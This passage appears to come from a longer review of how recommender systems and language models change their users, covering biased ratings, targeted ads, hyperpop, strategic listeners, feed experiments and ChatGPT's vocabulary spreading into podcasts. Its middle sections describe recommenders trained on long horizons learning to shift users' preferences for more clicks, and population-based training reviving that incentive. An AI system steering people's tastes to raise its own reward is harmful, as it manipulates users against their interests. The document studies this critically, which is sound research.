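The first difference is 0.71 standard deviations and the third 0.53, which are medium to large effects. In the joke experiment, ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of alteration. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (2013), also describes the effect as continuous and linear. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged widely, from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people's ratings followed the alterations closely and at least one person's tended to move in the opposite direction.

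In the first experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, a predicted rating shown after an episode influenced viewers' own ratings about as much as one shown beforehand. A number shown afterward can't change how funny the episode was, and the researchers infer that it acts when people are working out their answer. They conclude that viewers' preferences are malleable, but this result suggests a narrower effect, since viewers may have enjoyed the show as much as they otherwise would have and reported it differently. Asking them again a week later with no number on the screen, or seeing whether they chose to watch another episode, would show whether the number had changed more than one answer.

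The researchers also tested whether trust mattered by telling some people that the recommender was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative. The difference between high and low numbers then fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that people respond to a system's apparent reliability, but the drop of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be chance. The paper also reports the remaining effect as 0.16 standard deviations, when its own means and standard deviations imply 0.27. Like Vicente and Matute's result on warnings about AI error, this one is encouraging but inconclusive.

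### How a wrong prediction can look right

Developers often judge a recommender by how close its predictions come to the ratings people later give. Suppose a man would have given a film 3 stars, but the system predicts 4 and shows him that number. If his rating moves 35% of the way toward it, as in the joke experiment, he gives 3.35 on average. The measured error falls from 1 point to 0.65, although the prediction is no closer to the rating he would have given without seeing it.

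The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this effect inflates the measured accuracy of a system that displays unaltered predictions. For jokes, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between prediction and rating was 1.07 points when no number was shown and 0.99 when the unaltered prediction was shown. For television shows, the gap was 0.95 without a number and 0.97 with one. Showing the prediction therefore appeared to improve accuracy by about 8% for jokes and not at all for television. These comparisons are crude, since the jokes without numbers came last and only about half the participants rated them. But if everyone's rating had moved 35% of the way toward the number, the gap for jokes would have shrunk by much more than 8%. Perhaps people rated a little higher after any high number and a little lower after any low one, whatever their own opinion.

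The ratings also become data for later predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that two people who give the same rating after seeing different numbers may have different tastes, but the system will treat them as having the same taste. They also ask how far repeated biased recommendations could pull people. A simple model gives a partial answer. Suppose the system overrates a film by 1 point, users' ratings move by 0.35 of any displayed error, and the system then replaces its prediction with the average of the new ratings. A single mistake then fades, with the error falling to 0.35 points in the next round, then 0.12, then 0.04.

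An error that something keeps renewing does not. If the system always displays its estimate plus 1 point, the error in its data, *b*, settles where

*b* = 0.35(*b* + 1),

which gives *b* ≈ 0.54. Users would then be rating the film about half a point too high for as long as the practice continued. A retailer with stock to clear would have a motive to do this, and the next section deals with systems that gain from changing their users. Real systems also keep old ratings, so a single mistake would take longer to disappear than it does in the model.

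Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased and found this "very problematic", probably because the bias varies so much between users and items. It recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings. One way is to hide the prediction until the user has answered. A platform could do this for a small random sample of ratings, so that it always has some ratings uninfluenced by its predictions to check the rest against.

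### Adverts that describe their reader

A predicted rating is about one film, but a recommendation can also imply something about the person who receives it. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied behavioural targeting, in which advertisers choose adverts based on people's browsing, searches and purchases. The paper proposed that such an advert works as an implied label. Someone who knows that an algorithm picked it for them may conclude that the algorithm has detected something about them.

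In an experiment described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then all saw the same advert, for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advert was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students who were told it was based on their browsing were more likely to say that the advert suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Telling students that the advert was based on characteristics such as age and gender did not make them more likely to say they would buy the coupon.

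A student can recognise what an advert implies without believing it, so the answers about sophistication are weak evidence of a changed self-image. Another experiment gives stronger evidence. People who believed that their browsing had prompted an advert for an environmentally friendly product saw themselves as "greener" than other participants did. They were also more willing to give money to an environmental charity, which the advert had not mentioned. Merely being persuaded that the product was good would not have given them a reason to donate.

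The effect disappeared when the label did not fit. Adverts for outdoor products did not influence people who had no interest in outdoor activities. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers call this good news because it means targeting has to be accurate before it affects how people see themselves.

"Plausible" would be a better word than "accurate". In the restaurant experiment, every student saw the same advert, whatever their browsing history. Those who thought they might be more sophisticated than they had realised were responding to an inference that no algorithm had made. People know enough about their own past to reject absurd labels, but not a flattering one that is only slightly wrong. Someone who hikes twice a year can't easily tell whether "outdoorsy" describes them, and an advert for boots gives them no new evidence.

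Outside the laboratory, the effect may be less common. It depends on people knowing that an advert is targeted at them, and Ohio State University notes that few people understand the small blue triangle that marks such adverts. A single advert is also soon forgotten. Labels have a better chance of lasting when many people see them and use them to talk to each other.

### Hyperpop, from metadata to musicians

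Spotify, the music-streaming service, sorts artists into small categories it calls microgenres. *How Hyperpop, a small Spotify playlist, grew into a big deal* (Dandridge-Lemco, 2020) describes how one of them became the name of a musical movement. Glenn McDonald, whose job at Spotify was to find and classify emerging sounds, first saw the word "hyperpop" in 2014, applied to the experimental British record label PC Music. He counted it as a microgenre in 2018, once enough artists shared a similar loud, exuberant electronic style. The following year the duo 100 gecs became popular online, and Spotify's editors started a playlist for music like theirs, taking its name from McDonald's data.

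The category was therefore partly a human invention. People coined the word, an analyst working with the platform's data decided when it described a real group, and editors presented it to listeners. Michigan Public (2025) credits McDonald with the playlist itself, but Dandridge-Lemco names Lizzy Szabo as its lead curator.

By November 2020 the playlist had about 120,000 subscribers, compared with 13 million for one of Spotify's most popular. But Szabo said its listeners added songs to their own libraries at a rate that rivalled that of the biggest playlists. Vice's *This is hyperpop* called it the main means of promoting and codifying the genre. Largely because of the playlist, osquinn, a 15-year-old from Virginia, had over a million streams for a one-minute song she had recorded at home.

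The category's boundaries soon affected people's incomes. In September 2020 A. G. Cook, the founder of PC Music, guest-curated the playlist and added 50 songs, including some by Kate Bush and the hip-hop producer J Dilla, to show where the style had come from. His choices pushed many of the regular artists down the list. According to osquinn, some of them had been living on the money they earned from the playlist.

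Artists had mixed responses to the hyperpop label. The singer glaive said that even his ordinary pop songs were put in the category because he was friends with the people in it, while Laura Les of 100 gecs became less hesitant to use the term as its meaning widened. *Goodbye hyperpop* (Yalcinkaya, 2022) called it the internet's most hated "genre". Michigan Public reports that hyperpop has since produced subgenres such as glitchcore and digicore, whose factions dispute the media's account of who belongs where.

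This history shows that a category from a recommender can direct attention and money. It is weaker evidence that the category changed anyone's taste, or the music itself. Many of the artists already knew each other through the chat service Discord, and 100 gecs were popular before the playlist existed, so a scene with some other name might have developed anyway. Spotify could investigate this by checking whether listeners who never used the playlist also tended to play these artists together, which would mean the category described something the playlist had not created. If only the playlist's users did so, Spotify would partly be finding its own grouping in its data.

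### When the classified change the class

In *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking calls this sort of process the "looping effect", in which classifying people changes them and the changes then alter the classification. His main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, typically in patients with two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities had become one of the standard symptoms. Clinics, conferences and television talk shows spread the idea of what such a patient was like, and new patients came to resemble it.

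Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, divides the loop into two parts. First, people respond to a classification, perhaps by identifying with it and acquiring new traits. Then the classifiers revise the category, or their beliefs about it, to fit how those people have changed. The process can repeat indefinitely. It can also be self-defeating, because people who reject a label may change their behaviour until it no longer applies. Sometimes others in society press for the category to be wider or narrower. In the case of hyperpop, some musicians embraced the name, others resisted it, and Cook tried to widen it by adding older music.

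The looping effect can occur even when people in a category are sincere and their traits existed before the category was named. Hacking argues that people with the traits of high-functioning autism existed in 1950, but nobody could then understand themselves, or deal with friends and employers, *as* a high-functioning autistic person. Likewise, musicians were making distorted electronic pop before 2019, but they could not yet aim for a place on the Hyperpop playlist or argue about whether they deserved one.

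Looping also makes it harder to check whether a classification was right. Whether a group of stones in Go is safe does not depend on what the players or their engines believe, but a prediction about a person can come true because the person learns of it. If a system wrongly labels someone as a fan of a genre and shows them little else, they may love the genre a year later. The label may have caused that taste, so the taste does not prove that the label was correct when it was applied. The useful evidence is what the person liked before they encountered the label, or what similar people came to like without it.

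### Users who train the system

In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann argues that the real difficulty with classifying people is that they respond in wayward ways that defeat the classifiers' existing theories. Change alone isn't the problem, since many natural things change too. Users of recommender systems often respond in this wayward way. Many act on their own ideas about how the algorithm works.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing new. Separately, they told half the participants that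 they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. The player in fact chose all the songs at random, so any differences between the groups came from what participants believed.

People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked their listening time. Participants who expected recommendations pressed the buttons 3.6 more times than those who did not. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, apparently because they preferred giving the algorithm information to enjoying the music.

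Cen and colleagues conclude that users act strategically to get better recommendations. The results fit that account, except that the information about likes had no detectably greater effect on participants who expected recommendations than on the others. Cen and colleagues call this surprising, since the information should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations if people were trying to improve their own. Participants with nothing to gain may have been carrying over habits from Spotify, or helping the researchers by giving feedback that seemed useful. The experiment shows that people change their behaviour to suit what they think a system measures, but their reasons are less clear.

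Participants' own accounts do show that some people behave strategically on real platforms. One participant disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. Others avoided clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed, for fear of hearing nothing else, or used private browsing and separate accounts to keep stray clicks from influencing their recommendations. One YouTube user clicked "like" on things they disliked so that the system could not "pigeonhole" them. But the paper's estimate that 47% of participants behave strategically outside the laboratory deserves little weight, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten runs and the proportion varied between runs with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

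### Adapting is not adopting

The Blink-182 listener had formed a theory of how the recommender worked and adapted their ratings to it, but had not adopted its standard for judging songs. They gave a thumbs-up to a song they still thought was bad, because they believed the system would respond by playing more like it.

It is hard to tell from records of behaviour why a listener gave a song a thumbs-up. The listener may love the song, have been swayed by a predicted rating, or be sending the system a signal. Changing the conditions would help distinguish these explanations. An answer swayed by a predicted rating should shift when the rating is hidden. Strategic behaviour should change when users are told that the system now measures something else, as it did in the music experiment. If people have really adopted a label, it should still guide their choices where no recommender is tracking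 them, such as when they buy a concert ticket or describe themselves to a friend.

Even so, behaviour that people put on for a machine may stay with them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes research at Washington University in St. Louis using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. People who thought their choices would help train an AI refused unfair offers more often, although it cost them money, and they kept doing so after the AI was no longer involved. They were trying to teach the machine their own idea of fairness, not taking one from it. So behaviour that persists without the system does not prove that someone adopted the system's standard.

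These processes are hardest to separate in short-video feeds. Cen and colleagues hypothesise that strategic behaviour is even more common on platforms like TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm. Such a feed need not display a predicted rating or a category name, so users who wonder how the algorithm has classified them have to work it out from the videos they are shown. The advert experiments suggest that if their conclusion is plausible, it could change how they see themselves, even if the algorithm had not classified them that way. To test this, researchers could give people identical feeds, tell only some of them that the videos reflect their past viewing, and ask all of them to describe themselves several weeks later.

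## Recommender systems that gain by changing their users

A displayed rating or an implied label can change a user by accident. Engineers can also unintentionally encourage such changes when they train a recommender by rewarding it for a user's engagement over many sessions, because the user's tastes affect how much engagement the system can get later.

Suppose a recommender system gets an average of 0.6 clicks per session by serving a user's current tastes. It could instead push the user toward a taste that is easier to satisfy, perhaps because the platform has an endless supply of content that fits it. The user is less interested at first, so the system gets only 0.3 clicks in each of the first three sessions. By then the user's tastes have changed, and the system gets 0.9 clicks in every later session. Over ten sessions, it would get 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 clicks by serving current tastes and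 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.2 by changing them.

The push loses 0.3 clicks in each of the first three sessions and gains 0.3 in each one after that, so the losses and gains cancel out after six sessions. Pushing increases the total reward only if the horizon, the number of sessions over which the system adds up its reward, is longer than six. A system with a horizon of one session never pushes, because it would get 0.3 clicks in that session instead of 0.6.

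A recommender system can learn to change its users even if nobody intends this and its code doesn't mention preferences. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and adjusts itself toward those followed by a higher total reward. If some sequences of recommendations raise the total by changing users, the program can learn to make them, just as it might learn to recommend short videos at lunchtime because people prefer them then.

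In general, if a push loses *c* clicks a session for *n* sessions and then gains *g* clicks a session, it increases total clicks when the horizon exceeds *n*(1 + *c*/*g*) sessions. A push that loses 0.3 clicks a session for three sessions and then gains only 0.05 a session needs a horizon of more than 3 × (1 + 0.3/0.05) = 21 sessions. However small a lasting gain is, a long enough horizon makes the push worthwhile. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for cases in which a user has two possible sets of preferences and the system can permanently switch the user from one to the other.

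In one example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, so the system loses 100 points, but he then values each later one at 100, so its total is positive from the third video onwards. Bob would never have wanted this beforehand but wants it to continue once he has changed, so his satisfaction afterwards can't show that the change was good for him.

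Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in the data an algorithm receives that is caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users click on or by changing who its users are. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories, for example, may drive moderate readers away and leave an audience that is easier to predict, even though no reader's tastes have changed. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

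### Shortening the horizon

If long horizons create the incentive, engineers could reward a recommender only for the current session. Krueger and colleagues found that this approach doesn't reliably make a program ignore later rewards. In one of their tests, a program chose in each round between keeping half a point and giving it up to start the next round a full point better off. A program rewarded only for the current round should always keep the half point, and simple learning programs almost always did.

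The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to invest in the next round, although each was still trained only on its current reward. Programs that happened to invest tended to score better, so they were copied more often. Something similar could happen at a company that trains each recommender to do well in a single session but compares several versions after a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, because that selection would favor versions that do well over the whole month.

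The same training method also had this effect on a simulated news site, where it produced more accurate predictions of what readers would click but also faster and larger changes in their interests. The researchers had programmed the simulated readers to become more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top. The experiment therefore shows that a change in training can make a system exploit such responses more, even when its stated goal stays the same, but it doesn't show how real readers respond. Moving each program between different copies of the environment, so that it could not benefit from the later effects of its own actions, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

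A short horizon also creates problems. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait raises engagement today but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that optimizes for only one session ahead will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change users gradually, as in the ten-session example, but it can encourage changes that bring an immediate gain.

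### Penalising change that looks unsafe

Another approach is to keep the long horizon and penalise the system for changing its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before a new recommender reaches users.

They start from records of the lists that earlier recommenders showed people and the items people picked. They assume that people are more likely to pick items they value more. They then train a neural network to infer each user's next preferences from that user's history, and judge its inferences by how well they predict the user's next choice. To forecast how an untried recommender would change a whole population's preferences, they have it propose a list, use the network to simulate each user's choice, add that choice to the user's history and repeat.

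Deciding which preference shifts are bad is harder, so the researchers define "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. In one version, the safe preferences are those the user started with. In the other, they are the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The researchers call the change under this random recommender "natural".

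Preferences and items are both lists of numbers, and an item's value to a user is the sum of the products, *u* · *x*. The distance from a safe shift is

*D* = Σₜ (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *s*ₜ · *x*ₜ),

averaged over the possible futures. In this formula, *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ the user's preferences at that point, and *s*ₜ the safe preferences. Suppose the two numbers in each list stand for news and comedy. A user who started at (0.8, 0.2) has moved to (0.2, 0.8) and picks a pure comedy, (0, 1). The comedy is worth 0.8 to the user now and would have been worth 0.2 at the start, so this step adds 0.6 to the distance. If the user would have reached (0.6, 0.4) with random recommendations, it adds only 0.4 to the distance from natural change.

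Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, so they knew the users' true preferences. They made users' choices more predictable under some preferences than others, so a system could score higher by shifting users towards those preferences. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged by three sets of preferences. The penalised systems were trained to raise all three totals, weighted equally.

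| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that were worth nothing by their original preferences. The short-horizon system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty prevented most of this shift, but it reduced engagement in the long-horizon system by about 30%, to less than the short-horizon system produced without a penalty. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company that cared only about engagement would have no reason to adopt the penalty.

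These systems trained directly on the simulated users. In practice, a company would have to rely on the network's forecasts. These correctly ranked the penalised long-horizon system above the unpenalised one. But when both systems had trained on forecasts, the network estimated the unpenalised system's combined score on the three measures at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised system was much closer (15.15, against a true 15.52). The forecasts were therefore less reliable for the system in greater need of checking, and they made it look safer than it was.

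### What would have happened anyway

The weakest part of the proposal is its baseline, because random recommendations are not the same as no recommendations. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Someone who sees random videos every evening may discover a new hobby or get bored and give up on video altogether, and neither is what would have happened without the app. Even in the simulation, the preferences of users who received random recommendations drifted toward a different region from the one the other systems favoured.

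Even a perfect forecast of how someone would change without the recommender would not show whether the recommender's influence is harmful, because natural change can be bad and a system's influence can be good. With that forecast as the baseline, a drift into compulsive gambling would be classed as safe if it would have happened anyway, and a system would be penalised if its good recommendations taught someone to love French cinema. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

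The 2024 paper adds a problem adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would never pursue it unaided, and he would hate it if he became one. Judging outcomes by the preferences he would naturally have had gives a system a reason to change him. It will make him a poet and keep him one, because without its influence he would never have tried and would still want to be a poet.

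Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a weakness in each. Five of them differ mainly in whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The system gains by making the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | The user can't change their mind |
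| Those the user would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the user improve on them, and may still change the user, as with Derek |
| All those the user could come to have, which must all favour the system over doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last standard is the safest, but it would rule out most useful systems. Bob's two possible selves disagree about conspiracy videos, so the system could do nothing for him.

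### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users which changes to their preferences they would welcome. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recipe app that gradually changed his taste would benefit him, even if the change were unnatural. People also care how their preferences change. They may welcome a change that comes from learning something but object to the same change if someone else engineered it.

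The paper suggests that a recommender could warn users how an item might change them and ask for their consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right. Warnings would still require a good forecast of the item's effects, so they don't avoid the estimation problem. But users would decide which changes are acceptable, instead of designers guessing for them.

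But a system can change meta-preferences too, as Ashton and Franklin concede. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. This stability makes meta-preferences harder to change, but not impossible. In the ten-session example, suppose the system first needs three more sessions, also at 0.3 clicks each, to get the user to accept the new taste. The push now takes six sessions and increases total clicks only if the horizon exceeds 6 × (1 + 0.3/0.3) = 12 sessions. A system with a ten-session horizon would therefore not try to change the user's taste, but one with a twenty-session horizon still would.

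Designers could prevent this by recording people's meta-preferences at the start and ignoring later changes, but then users couldn't change their minds. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order some. She may have given in to temptation, or sensibly relaxed a rule that was making her miserable. A compromise would be to act on a changed answer only if the user repeats it after some time away from the system, which would at least make the answer depend less on what the system had just shown them.

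### What happens on real platforms

Simulations can show that a recommender has an incentive to change its users, but whoever builds the simulation decides how those users respond. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr reports that Evans and Kasirzadeh showed that a simple recommender will learn to polarise users if exposure to opposing views polarises them. Sparr built a similar simulation and says it is not meant to prove that this is happening now. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users saw only action and horror films and came to rate those genres more highly. These users were language models prompted to behave like people, so the result is weak evidence about people.

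Field evidence is more limited and mostly concerns political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), reports that one-sided recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. People watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so an effect that takes several sessions to develop would not have had time to appear.

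Longer experiments have found small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted constructive posts or reliable news. Together they reduced hostility between Democrats and Republicans by 0.03 standard deviations, or about one percentile point for an average person. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect after ten days on X. Researchers chose the direction of the change in both experiments, so the results show that a feed can alter attitudes slightly, but not that engagement-driven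 systems do so.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the views of those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. They also followed more conservative activists. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these measures.

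Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people keep following the accounts the algorithm led them to, so its influence continues after they switch it off. This would also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Users had already been exposed to the algorithm for years, so the experiment could not have detected a lasting change that had already happened. But people who had chosen the chronological feed on X may have been easier to influence in ways the researchers did not measure.

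The experiment doesn't show that X gained from any effect its algorithm had on people's opinions. Engagement rose when people switched to the algorithmic feed, but the posts there were also far more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. More entertaining posts would explain the rise even if users' preferences hadn't changed.

A lasting rise in engagement is no better evidence that tastes have changed. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed, boosting at most one clip per person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and that the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an existing taste for celebrity videos, which the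 recommender had not detected and then began to serve. On that account, 0.6 clicks in the ten-session example was never the best the system could do with the user's current tastes, and a detour uncovered content that got more clicks.

Click records look much the same whether a system has discovered a taste or created one. The platform recommended more celebrity content after the campaign, but it would have done so in either case. To tell which happened, the platform could stop the recommender from updating for some of the users who had seen a clip. If those users also begin to seek out more celebrity videos, their tastes have probably changed.

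Audits that use automated accounts avoid this confusion only because the accounts have no tastes to change. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes an author of one such audit as saying that someone who followed YouTube's recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. That is good evidence against the idea that the algorithm leads everyone to extremes, but it can't show what happens to a person who watches for a year.

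The theory is about recommenders' horizons, but none of these experiments compared recommenders with different horizons. A platform could do this by randomly assigning users to a system trained on single sessions or to one trained on months of engagement. After half a year, it would give both groups the same feed and see whether their choices differed. It should also ask users, including those who had left, whether they were glad of any change, since a system can improve its figures by driving away the users it fails to please.

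## Language models: borrowed words, framings and opinions

Recommender systems mostly choose among things that people have made. A language model writes its own sentences, so its users can pick up its words, its opinions, or its framings, meaning its assumptions about what kind of thing is under discussion and which features matter. These can change separately. Someone may start saying "delve" without changing any opinion, for example. Yet people often treat evidence of one change as evidence of another. Hiromu Yakura, a lead author of a large study of borrowed words, told Communications of the ACM that a shift in language can reshape thinking, culture and public discourse, but the study measured only the shift in language.

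### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted a model's vocabulary, because the model may have written it. One analysis cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) implies that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI overuses became more common in news writing while matched comparison words did not, but journalists can also use AI to write.

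Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore studied conversation. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they took about 18,000 scientific abstracts, asked several of the OpenAI models behind the chatbot to polish them, and counted how many abstracts contained each word before and after. A word's "GPT score" is

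ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of the original abstracts that contain the word and *q* the share of the polished ones. A word that goes from 1% of abstracts to 10% scores about 2.4. "Delve" scored more than 4, which means that polishing raised the odds of finding it in an abstract more than fiftyfold.

The researchers then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from 2017 to April 2026. They kept the 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) that had at least two speakers and that a classifier trained on human ratings labeled unscripted. They transcribed every episode with the same software. They had noticed that the word "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts from May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software.

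To estimate how often each favoured word would have been used without ChatGPT, they compared it with words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids. They chose the 100 whose use had followed the most similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and weighted them so that their combined use matched that path as closely as possible. They left out close synonyms because if people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes rarer, and using it for comparison would exaggerate the rise of "delve".

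The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its comparison.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" diverged from its comparison more than any of the 100 other words the researchers tested the same way. The evidence is weaker for other podcast categories, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly rarer.

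Other favoured words rose too. Of the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose after the release and eight fell, with 13 of the rises and two of the falls clearly distinguishable from chance. The paper puts the typical peak for these words at about 50% above the comparison, but a peak is the highest point in a noisy series. The paper's estimate of the average trend is smaller, an extra 0.030 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a rise of about 11% over 18 months (10^(0.030 × 1.5) ≈ 1.11).

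### Were the words already spreading?

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared unscripted podcasts from 2019–2021 with episodes of the same podcasts from 2023–2025, 22.1 million words in all. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. But comparing two periods can't show whether the rise began before ChatGPT. ChatGPT learned its vocabulary from people, so it may have favoured words that were already becoming fashionable.

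The content of the podcasts also changed. "Align" had one of the clearest increases, from 18.8 to 25.6 uses per million words, but technology podcasts had more reason to discuss AI alignment after 2022. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, so words he and his guests like would seem to spread even if nobody's speech had changed. Two words on the AI list, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly rarer.

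Yakura and colleagues tested the rival explanation by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in other months. They tried 28 false dates early enough for the following 18 months to end before the real release. On average, use of the favoured words did not accelerate after these dates. Acceleration appeared only once the 18-month window reached the real release, and was greatest for a starting date of September 2023. A fashion that had been growing for years should have shown up earlier. The rise was also largest among the words with the highest GPT scores, so an unrelated fashion would have had to begin at about the same time and involve the same words.

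This makes ChatGPT the most likely cause, but it doesn't show how speakers picked up the words. Some may have learned them from the chatbot, and others from colleagues or from articles it had edited. To see whether direct contact is enough, the researchers had 496 people play an image-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles and described new images aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

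The players were describing the new images for a supposed future player of the same game, so they may have reused words that had already worked in it. When asked which word they preferred, the players chose the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Recording their ordinary conversations a week later would be a better test of lasting change. People also copy the words of human partners, and Yakura and colleagues consider the effect similar in size. However, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites research in which people matched their partner's vocabulary more closely when they believed the partner was a computer.

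### A word people stopped using

"Delve" began to decline in podcasts in mid-2024. By then, many people knew it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models were using it less. When GPT-3.5 polished a set of scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. The odds rose 40-fold with GPT-4o and fell slightly with GPT-5.

Less exposure could explain a return to the old level, but not easily a fall below it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid a word that might make them sound like a machine. If so, people can undo this kind of adoption once they notice it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed above their comparisons. But in the sample from all categories, "delve" had risen by only 9% and ended 35% below its comparison, which makes the fall harder to interpret. Either many people who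 had never picked up the word began to avoid it, or the comparison had become unreliable after three years.

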